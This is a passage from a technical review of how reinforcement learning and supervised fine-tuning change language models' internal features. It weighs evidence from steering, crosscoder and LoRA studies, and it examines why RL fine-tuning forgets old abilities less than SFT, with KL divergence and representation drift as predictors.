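But steering mostly reproduced the required answer format. The published confidence intervals fit a test of 120 questions, so the lenient scores correspond to 33, 40 and 37 correct answers, and differences that small could easily be chance. The base model was already reaching most of these answers but failing to present them as the grader required. The paper's abstract states that steering recovers about 80% of RL's performance gain and takes this as a sign that RL draws out abilities the model already has. The table supports that conclusion for how answers are presented, but it shows little about reasoning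 because short RL hardly improved it.

Steering at layer 27 of 28 also provides limited evidence. Almost no computation remains after that layer, so steering there mainly makes certain next tokens more likely.

### What the base model could already solve

A better test of reasoning is whether the base model can ever solve the problems that RL seems to have taught it to solve. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after RL. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. A single sample was correct 23.5% of the time on average, and 8 samples included a correct answer for 78% of the problems.

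On these problems, RL made existing solutions more likely. However, GSM8K problems are fairly easy, and a model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. The base model also answered each of these 29 problems correctly at least once in 64 attempts, so the experiment doesn't show what RL does on problems that the base model fails in all 64.

Worked examples in the prompt can also draw out hidden ability, without any training. They raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL model scored 61.4%. The gain from examples was therefore nearly as large as the gain from RL on GSM8K, but only about a third as large on MATH-500.

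Longer training gives some evidence of a real gain in reasoning. Du and colleagues traced an apparent plateau in the short run to a decayed learning rate. When they trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. If this test also had 120 questions, that is 13 more correct answers, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Use of the wrapper rose far more, from 10.8% of answers to 98.3%.

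Even a real gain in reasoning wouldn't prove that the model has a new feature, because better use of old features could produce it. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark for this question, with target features known in advance because they built them in, but they report no outcome for it in the results or the appendix.

### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features that seem to support arithmetic. They looked for features that were strong in the base model's rare correct solutions, distinguished hard math problems from trivial ones, grew stronger under RL on several benchmarks, and dominated the later part of each solution.

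Removing this set from the RL model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, and on MATH-500 from 20.8% to 11.7%. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. Scores on MMLU, the science test ARC-Challenge and a logic test barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the paper's table of these results also lists losses of 30 to 37 points on GSM8K. The effect was clear in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but inconclusive in the two larger ones.

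The controls could be stronger. Lenient grading ignores formatting, so removing formatting features should have little effect on the score. Removing random sets of the same number of features caused almost no loss, but the researchers had chosen the arithmetic features partly because they were very active late in a solution. Most random features will be less active, so removing them disturbs the model less. Random features matched for activation strength, like those Fujisawa and Kondo used, would be a fairer control.

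In the reverse experiment, Du and colleagues forced the arithmetic features to a high value in the base model. Accuracy rose by at most 6 points, compared with about 34 points from RL. The base model activates these features, but their strength fades as it writes, while the RL model keeps them active to the end. RL seems to have changed how long the model uses the features. Forcing them to a constant value can't reproduce that change, because the value doesn't depend on what the model is doing at each step.

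### Features that raise scores on other subjects

Shi and colleagues asked which features allow a model trained by RL on mathematics to do better on other subjects. For each of their five non-mathematical benchmarks, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. On the last token of each question, they computed every feature's strength in both models and averaged the difference. They kept only the features whose average difference on every benchmark was at least 20% of that benchmark's largest. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

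Using the same questions, they then set these features to zero in the RL models and to a fixed high value of 3.0 in the base models. They repeated both experiments on LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (everyday physics), two benchmarks they had not used to choose the features. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows the accuracy from guessing.

| Test | Zeroed, Qwen3-4B RL | Zeroed, Qwen2.5-7B RL | Amplified, Qwen3-4B base | Amplified, Qwen2.5-7B base | Guessing |
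|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 | 20 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 | 20–25 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 | 25 |
| LogiQA (unseen) | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 | 25 |
| PIQA (unseen) | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 | 50 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the necessary knowledge and that RL strengthens a small set of features that put this knowledge to use. A serious flaw in their test weakens this evidence that RL makes old features stronger. The test questions were chosen so that the base model's accuracy is zero and the RL model's is 100%, so any disturbance that changes some answers can only raise the base model's score and lower the RL model's.

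A base model that began to answer at random would gain 25 points on a test with four options. Only about half of the gains in the table are clearly above that level. None of the four gains on the two unseen tasks reaches it, though these tasks should give the best evidence that the features are general. Some of the other gains are harder to explain by guessing, especially the 55.6 points on SciQ. Even if amplification moved every wrong answer to a random different option, the gain would be only about 33 points.

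Choosing questions on which the two models disagree makes flipped answers more likely. If RL changed the model only slightly, many of these questions are probably close calls, and another small change could flip their answers too.

Shi and colleagues report no control with random features, which would show how much any disturbance of the same size changes these scores. They also don't report how amplification affected questions the base model answered correctly. If it made as many right answers wrong as it corrected, the overall score would not improve. Running both interventions on the full benchmarks, with random features of matched strength as a control, would provide both missing results.

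The way they chose the features is also a problem, because it can make an unchanged feature look stronger. A crosscoder adds the outputs of two encoders to get a feature's strength, but the researchers ran each model's encoder separately. Suppose a cookery feature is equally strong in both models, and the crosscoder takes 70% of its reading from the RL model and 30% from the base model. A combined strength of 3 would then split into 2.1 and 0.9, and the feature would appear to have grown by 1.2 on every benchmark although nothing had changed. This might help explain why the feature sets for different benchmarks overlapped so much, by more than 80% in some cases.

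*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives somewhat cleaner evidence that a model can have reasoning features it doesn't fully use. Steering with a reasoning feature found on GSM8K improved scores on GSM8K and on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Steering with a feature found on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, also improved scores on GSM8K and BBH, but not on GPQA itself.

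### Removing and adding features in distilled models

Baek and Tegmark's experiments on distilled models suggest instead that some features matter only after fine-tuning. They studied words that signal steps in reasoning, such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "However". They set to zero the features active on these words that had an NRN above 0.5 and were among the most frequently active. They then measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The logits fell markedly in the distilled model but barely changed in the base model.

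Baek and Tegmark infer that these features cause the reasoning behaviour in the distilled model and have relatively little effect in the base model. But part of this contrast comes from how the features were selected. A feature with an NRN above 0.5 has a longer decoder vector in the distilled model, so removing it takes more out of that model's activations than out of the base model's (four times as much at an NRN of 0.8). Features just above 0.5 would be a fairer test, because removing them takes nearly the same amount out of both models, but Baek and Tegmark don't report results for them separately.

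They also steered the distilled model with single features. Adding one feature made it check its answer to "What is 5-1?" repeatedly. Another made it deal with a simple number sequence in a few lines, instead of going back and forth at length as before. The same approach failed to make the base model correct itself more. These are individual examples, not measured rates, but they suggest that the base model lacks something the distilled model has.

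Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that fine-tuning can change how a model uses a feature it already has. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They identified a direction in the activations of the base model Llama 3.1 8B and added it to the version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. This made the distilled model backtrack more, but adding the same direction to the base model did not have that effect.

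So the base model already had the direction but did not backtrack in response to it. Fine-tuning seems to have connected an old feature to a new behaviour, which could also explain why Baek and Tegmark could not steer the base model. A crosscoder at a single layer can easily miss such a change, because it compares how strongly each model writes a feature, not how later layers use it.

### How small can the update be?

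Another way to judge how much fine-tuning adds is to restrict what it can change. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, using the smallest possible form of LoRA. For each weight matrix $W$ they trained only two vectors, $a$ and $b$, so that the matrix's output for an input $x$ becomes

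$$Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

Each addition measures the input along one direction, $a$, and writes the result along another direction, $b$. The model had 448 additions, which together had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model itself.

| Test | Base model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
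| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

1,000 examples and such a small update seem too little to teach a model to reason from scratch, so most of the ability was probably there already. The training was SFT on another model's answers, so RL is not the only method that can draw out existing ability. But the update could still have added some new features, because less than 0.03% of 32 billion parameters can be several million numbers.

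The value $a \cdot x$ shows when each addition is active. The additions were active more often than the base model's ordinary neurons on answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. One was active on "Wait". The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 values together. A language model classified 62% of the autoencoder's features as having a single clear meaning, compared with 22% of the individual additions.

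Switching off the additions in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, lowered scores but left them above the base model's. Switching off those in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, lowered them much more. Steering was inconclusive, since it had little effect until the directions were more than 50 times their normal strength, and then the model tended to backtrack. The update as a whole clearly improves reasoning, but what any single direction contributes is uncertain.

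### The case that fine-tuning adds something

The clearest candidates for new features involve exact formats. In the tool-use experiment by Shportko and colleagues, the base model normally never named the right tool. When the researchers replaced its activations with reconstructions from crosscoders trained on both the base model and the RL model, it named the right tool in 6.8% of cases on average, but it never produced the exact tool-call format with any of the 48 crosscoders. The researchers suggest that the two models partly share the features for choosing a tool, while the format depends on features specific to the RL model.

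The first half of that explanation is uncertain, because the crosscoders were trained on tool-use text and may have supplied some of the ability. Other results from the same experiment also suggest that the changed features are old ones. Amplifying 38 features that the crosscoder shared between the two models raised correct tool choices in the RL model by 62.5 points, almost as much as the 65 points gained by amplifying the single feature reserved for that model.

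Fine-tuning can change a model far more than it did in these cases. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, erased about 80% of the concepts in the original dictionary and made the dictionary's reconstructions worse than a constant guess. Simply strengthening old features can't explain this result. But the concepts aren't necessarily new, because the old dictionary would also fail if the model had kept the same concepts and moved them to new directions.

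For small and medium-sized language models trained on mathematics, the evidence suggests that the changed features are old ones that the model now uses more often, for longer or for new purposes. The best support comes from the 29 problems that the base model could already solve, the backtracking direction and the tiny LoRA update. Shi and colleagues' interventions add little support until someone repeats them with a random control.

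However, this evidence comes from a subject covered in the models' earlier training, so it is unsurprising that they already had useful features for it. Steering experiments are also biased towards finding old features, because they can show that an existing direction is enough to produce a behaviour but not that training used it. A stricter test would be to teach a model something that its earlier training could not have contained and check whether the matching feature starts at zero.

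## Does more change in features mean more forgetting?

If changes in features cause forgetting, models whose features changed more should forget more, whichever method trained them. Testing this requires many fine-tuned models that changed and forgot by different amounts, but Shi and colleagues had only one SFT model and one RL model for each base model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of language models, and trained a small network well over a thousand times, then compared how well several measures of change predicted forgetting. Change in activations was a mediocre predictor, while KL divergence on the new task was a very good one. But they did not measure sparse features, so it is still unknown whether a long NRN tail predicts forgetting.

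### Learning a new task and keeping the old ones

The language model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. For SFT, the researchers used mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry solutions written by GPT-4o, keeping only correct answers. For RL, they used a variant of GRPO that rewarded success and had no KL penalty. They trained models with many settings, then found the ones that still scored highest on old benchmarks at each level of accuracy on the new task.

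The RL models' old scores hardly moved as they improved on the new task, while the SFT models lost some of their old abilities. In mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, the loss was modest at first and grew quickly as the models approached high accuracy. The researchers found the same contrast between RL and SFT in a robot-control model that they trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. SFT on chemistry gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

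In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the learning rate for SFT was 50 times the rate for RL, so the higher rate could have caused the differences they found. In this experiment the ranges overlapped, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL, so a higher rate alone can't explain why SFT forgets more. This doesn't tell us whether SFT's long tail of changed features would still appear if the rates were matched.

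### A network small enough to train hundreds of times

RL on language models takes too much compute for a thorough search for predictors of forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version of the problem called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit, which is correct if both digits are even or both are odd. For an image of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network can therefore reach perfect accuracy in many ways, much as a language model can word a correct solution in many ways.

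The researchers first trained the network on 500 digit images and 500 images of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. One version of SFT taught it to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another taught it to answer 0 or 4, picked at random, for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any even answer for an even digit and any odd answer for an odd one. With 15 learning rates, several other settings and checkpoints saved along the way, each method gave about 500 runs.

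They fitted a separate quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure of change. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, base model first (forward KL) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, fine-tuned model first (reverse KL) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed changes in output probability) | 0.80 |
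| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L2, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Forward KL did so well partly because it responds strongly when a model stops giving answers it used to give. Before fine-tuning, the network should give each of the five even digits a probability of about 0.2 when it sees a 6. If SFT raises the answer 0 to 0.96 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others, the KL divergence is

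0.2 × log(0.2/0.96) + 4 × 0.2 × log(0.2/0.01) ≈ 2.1

A network that keeps all five answers at a probability of 0.2 has a KL divergence of zero, and both networks get parity right almost every time. Fine-tuning that teaches only the first network's answers therefore produces a large KL divergence without making the network better at the task than the second one.

On the language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That is plausible, but other causes of forgetting may also matter more in a language model than in a three-layer network.

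The best evidence that KL affects forgetting, rather than just correlating with it, comes from changing the labels. For each ParityMNIST image, the researchers calculated the correct answers that would change the network's outputs least, then ran SFT on those answers. This SFT model forgot less than the RL models did. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL, and the amount it causes depends heavily on the answers used for training. These labels probably also reduce the change in activations and weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of KL from the effects of other changes that accompany it.

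### Why activation change was a poor predictor

When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against activation change, SFT and RL followed different curves. The same activation change could go with different amounts of forgetting under the two methods, so a single curve through all the runs would fit poorly. Activation change could still predict forgetting well within one method, but the paper gives no separate fits to test this. When they plotted forgetting against KL instead, the runs from both methods and both sets of SFT labels fell on one curve.

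The raw distance between activations also reveals little about which features changed. In the French recipe example, tripling the strength of cookery moves the activation from (3.6, 0.8) to (4.8, 2.4), while making French five-thirds as strong moves it to (5.6, 0.8). The L2 distance is 2 in both cases, but a crosscoder would give the cookery feature an NRN of 0.75 in the first case and the French feature an NRN of 0.63 in the second. If an old ability depends on only one of these features, the NRN could in principle predict its loss better than the L2 distance does.

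Other measures of representations have done better. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through their language models and compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. This comparison ignores rotations of the activations, which a raw distance counts as change. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, the RL model's similarity to the base model was 0.94 (1 means unchanged) and the SFT model's was 0.56. The SFT model also forgot more, as the feature account predicts, but the researchers did not test whether this measure predicts forgetting across their runs.

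*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) tested a closely related measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), in 48 fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP. Some runs trained all the weights and others used LoRA. Models with higher CKA to the original kept more of their old accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.95 in another 48 runs on two new datasets, which Xia had set aside to check the result. It was nearly as high after the first of six passes through the training data as at the end.

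Xia's result is the strongest evidence that change in representations can predict forgetting, and it conflicts with Shenfeld and colleagues' table less than it seems to. Xia used rank correlation, which requires only that runs be ranked correctly by forgetting, while the R² in Shenfeld's table also requires predicting the amounts. All of Xia's runs used supervised training, so they did not include the comparison between SFT and RL, where activation change failed to predict forgetting. Xia also varied the learning rate over a thirtyfold range, and a higher rate increases both forgetting and nearly every kind of change. Overall weight change had a rank correlation of 0.84 with forgetting in the first 48 runs, and Xia could not show statistically that CKA was a better predictor.

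One measure in Xia's experiment, the spread of the model's attention over an image, failed in much the same way as activation change. It tracked forgetting closely within a single combination of dataset and training method, but more forgetting went with wider attention in some combinations and narrower attention in others. Across all 48 runs the correlation fell to 0.36, which shows that a measure that works well within one training recipe can be useless for comparing different recipes.

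Drift and forgetting can also rise together because something else causes both. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of a model's original training, always for the same number of steps. Developers often lower the learning rate near the end of that training. In the small language model SmolLM, forgetting and drift in the representations both increased once the original training reached that point. The paper attributes both increases to sharpness, meaning that the same small change in the weights has a larger effect on the model's loss. Under this explanation, drift is a sign that the model is sensitive to weight changes and needn't be the cause of its forgetting.

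### What about the norms of sparse features?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured the NRN tails of many fine-tuned models and checked whether longer tails go with more forgetting. The closest work is *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), which describes forgetting as the result of features changing length or direction. It uses crosscoders to follow the features of one image model as the model learns a series of tasks. Its theory gives two reasons to doubt that the number of changed features predicts forgetting well.

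A feature can become harder to read even if it has not changed at all. They measure how cleanly a layer represents feature $i$, with vector $\phi_i$, by its allocated capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all the features, including $i$, so feature $i$ has a capacity of 1 if no other feature overlaps with it. If the French vector is (1, 0) and the cookery vector is (0.6, 0.8), French has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. If fine-tuning triples the length of the cookery vector, French's capacity falls to 1/(1 + 3.24), or about 0.24. French's NRN is still 0.5 and a crosscoder would count it as shared, but it is harder for later layers to separate it from cookery.

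Many features can change without harming anything. In the paper's simplified model, training on a new task doesn't push features to change if the task doesn't use them. The damage is worst when the new task uses an old feature in a way that conflicts with its old role. This model has only one layer and assumes training adjusts each feature directly, so unused features may be less protected in a real transformer.

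### Drift in a 14-billion-parameter model

The comparison closest to Shi and colleagues' is in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO for RL and Qwen3-32B as the teacher for SFT. One SFT model imitated answers the teacher wrote in its "thinking" mode, with long reasoning, and the other its shorter non-thinking answers.

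To measure drift, they found the two directions along which the activations varied most and recorded how far the average activation moved along them, combining all the layers. The table shows this shift in the paper's own units, next to accuracy in percent. The non-reasoning score is the average of four tests, which cover conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting false information.

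| Model | MATH500 | Non-reasoning score | Shift on mathematics | Shift on non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.4 | 45.7 | – | – |
| SFT, thinking | 85.0 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| SFT, non-thinking | 77.2 | 29.0 | 21.4 | 113.7 |
| RL | 87.8 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 36.9 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that RL preserves the model's representations and SFT disrupts them. That holds for mathematics, but on non-reasoning tasks (the last column), the amount of drift does not rank the three models correctly by how much they forgot. The RL model moved almost as far as the thinking SFT model, yet it scored 32 points higher. The non-thinking SFT model moved three times as far as the thinking one but forgot less. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, and measuring only two directions out of thousands can miss much of the change.

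Changes in output probabilities track forgetting somewhat better. On MATH500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for the non-thinking SFT model and 0.084 for the RL model. On the instruction-following test, it was 0.283 for the SFT model and 0.019 for the RL model. The RL model also forgot less, as Shenfeld and colleagues' law predicts.

The researchers also measured how highly the base model ranked each token that the fine-tuned models wrote. The average difference in rank was about 1 for the RL model and 10.6 for the non-thinking SFT model. When they asked for a resignation email, 14 tokens changed rank in the RL model's answer and 158 in an SFT model's, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". That SFT model seems to have reasoned at length about a simple request, which also meant its answer had more tokens that could change rank. Some of its apparent forgetting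 may therefore come from a new habit of long reasoning that interferes with its answers, rather than from lost knowledge.

### Do attention heads predict forgetting better than KL?

An apparent counterexample to the KL law comes from Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They studied circuits, sets of model components that together produce a behaviour. The components here were attention heads, which make up the model's attention layers; Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 576.

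To find the circuit for chemistry questions, the researchers ran the model on a question and on an altered version, for example with the answer options swapped. They then searched for a small set of heads whose outputs, when copied from the altered version, would change the answer to match that version. The base model's circuit had 297 heads. After fine-tuning on science questions, the RL model's circuit included about 68% of those heads and the SFT model's included 52%. The RL model also forgot less, even though its KL divergence from the base model was larger.

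These percentages are less impressive when compared with chance. The RL model's circuit had about 296 heads, or 51% of all the heads in the model, so a random set of that size would include about 51% of the base circuit. A random set the size of the SFT model's 265-head circuit would include about 46%, so SFT's 52% is barely above chance. Either SFT rebuilt the circuit almost completely or the search gives unstable results. Running the search twice on the base model would show how much its results vary without fine-tuning, but the paper reports no such test.

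The result on KL doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues either, because the experiment differs from theirs in two ways. Rojas Nunez and colleagues started RL from the SFT model, so the RL model's distance from the base includes whatever SFT had already done. They also measured KL on the old tasks, while the law concerns KL on the new one. The training order also makes the circuit result puzzling, because the RL model kept more of the base circuit than the SFT model it came from. RL must have restored some of the lost heads, unless the difference is noise. The paper's plot of training shows both models starting with the whole base circuit, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the method.

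A larger KL on old tasks can go with better performance because KL measures the size of a change, not whether it helps. If a model moves from 50% to 90% on the correct answer, the KL divergence is 0.51, the same as if it had moved to 90% on the wrong one. The RL model may have become more confident in answers that were already right, but the paper gives neither the KL values nor the benchmark scores, so we can't check this.

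### Does RL leave most weights alone?

Forgetting may also depend on how many weights fine-tuning changes. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports that RL left 70% to 95% of the weights unchanged in several models, while SFT left only 5% to 15% unchanged. Two RL runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Balashov suggests that RL preserves old knowledge because it leaves most of the network unchanged. The paper is careless in places (it expands GRPO as "Gated PPO"), but Mukherjee and colleagues had made the same claim about sparse updates earlier in 2025.

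Shenfeld and colleagues tested the claim and traced the sparsity to rounding. Developers usually train language models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than about 0.00003 to a weight of that size is lost to rounding. At the learning rates Shi and colleagues used, one SFT update can move a weight by about 0.00005, which is enough to register, while one RL update can move it by only about 0.000001. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated RL in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

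RL therefore seems to change nearly all the weights by small amounts, so it can't be protecting old abilities by leaving most weights unchanged. Balashov also found that RL's changes to each weight matrix had nearly full rank, meaning they weren't confined to a few directions, and Shenfeld and colleagues found full rank for every method they tried.

RL may still forget less simply because it moves the weights less in total, but total movement was a weak predictor of forgetting in ParityMNIST. Where the weights change can matter more. When Xia trained only the last block of CLIP at a high learning rate, the weights changed more than in full fine-tuning at a lower rate, but the model kept 84% of its old accuracy, compared with 22% after full fine-tuning.

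### Later tests of the KL law

Some papers already build on the law, including *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which assumes it in a mathematical argument about self-distillation. Independent tests in language models support the law less strongly than the ParityMNIST results do.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They compared GRPO, SFT on a larger model's answers, and "self-SFT" on the base model's own correct answers. Each cell gives the KL divergence on the new task, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

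| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

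Across all 18 results, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an R² of only 0.27. But pooling the tasks is not a fair test of the law, because KL values were far larger on Countdown. A KL of 70.6 there came with no forgetting, while a KL of 39.3 on MMLU came with a loss of 34.6 points. Within IFEval, ranking the six models by KL gives the same order as ranking them by forgetting. The two rankings match less closely within the other two tasks. When self-SFT and SFT are compared on the same model and task, the one with the larger KL forgot more in both IFEval comparisons but less in the other four. In this experiment, KL clearly separates RL from both kinds of SFT, but it poorly predicts which of two SFT models will forget more.

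Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) got more discouraging results in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They taught models new facts from documents and correlated KL on those documents with losses in instruction following and mathematics. For synthetic news articles, the correlations for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. But each correlation was calculated from only six trained models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be distinguishable from zero. The comparison also includes no RL, so it omits the contrast between RL and other training methods, which KL captures best.

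By contrast, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the law over a wide range of settings. The researchers trained models of several sizes to be safe, then fine-tuned them on arithmetic problems with varying aggressiveness. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence per token grew, and helpfulness consistently dropped at a divergence of around 0.3.

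There is also a theoretical objection to using KL on the new task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that KL on an old task limits how much a model can forget there:

$$|\eta_{before} - \eta_{after}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{KL}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the average reward on the old task, $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average KL per token on the old task. If answers are one token long and rewards run from 0 to 1, a KL of 0.02 means the average reward can fall by at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the same KL gives a limit of 3.2, which is uninformative because the average reward can't fall by more than 1.

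KL on the new task gives no such guarantee. Luo and colleagues argue that it can stand in for KL on old tasks only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. They trained vision-language models on five recent, varied tasks in turn, from navigation to financial charts. The models trained with RL lost much of what they had learned on earlier tasks, and GRPO's usual KL penalty, which applies only to the current task, did not prevent this. Their experiment measured the loss of recently learned tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues mostly measured the loss of abilities the model already had.

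Even an accurate total would not show which abilities a model loses. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news articles, its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 49.9 to 24.5 and its instruction-following score fell from 80.7 to 65.8. Its scores on graduate-level science and a broad set of reasoning tasks fell by less than 2 points. The model lost the most on skills it had gained after its original training on general text. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 for this model and 0.56 to 0.98 for three others. The mathematics score ended slightly below the pretrained model's 27.4, as if fine-tuning on news had undone the later mathematics training.

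## Why does reinforcement learning tend to stay closer to the base model?

RL trains a model on its own answers, while SFT trains it on answers from elsewhere, which may be very different from its own. Experiments support this as the main reason RL usually ends with a smaller KL divergence from the base model. But SFT with gentle settings can also keep old abilities, so training on the model's own answers is probably only one way to stay close.

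### The two objectives side by side

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the SFT loss with the loss for policy gradient, the family of RL algorithms that includes GRPO:

$$L_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{data}}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

$$L_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts and answers. In SFT the answers come from a fixed source, $\pi_{data}$, such as a stronger model. In RL they come from π, the model in training, so the training text changes as the model does. RL also includes the advantage A(x, y), which lets it lower the probability of wrong answers, whereas SFT raises the probability of every answer it trains on.

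Either difference could explain why RL forgets less. To separate them, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods, one for each combination.

| Source of the answers | Learns only from correct answers | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers an advantage of 0. This amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled at every step. SimPO trains on pairs of answers, a correct one from the SFT data and a wrong one from another model, and widens the gap between their probabilities.

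1–0 Reinforce preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which both train on the model's own answers, also reached the same chemistry accuracy as the other two methods with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. These differences therefore depended on where the answers came from, not on whether the method lowered the probability of wrong answers.

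The comparison between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce is cleaner than the one with SimPO. SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, so they may include many that Qwen would rarely have written, and its loss also has a different form from GRPO's. The experiment covers only one task.

### The nearest correct model

There is also a mathematical reason to expect RL to stay close to the base model. Suppose a question has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, of which A and B are correct. The base model gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.1, C 0.4 and D 0.2.

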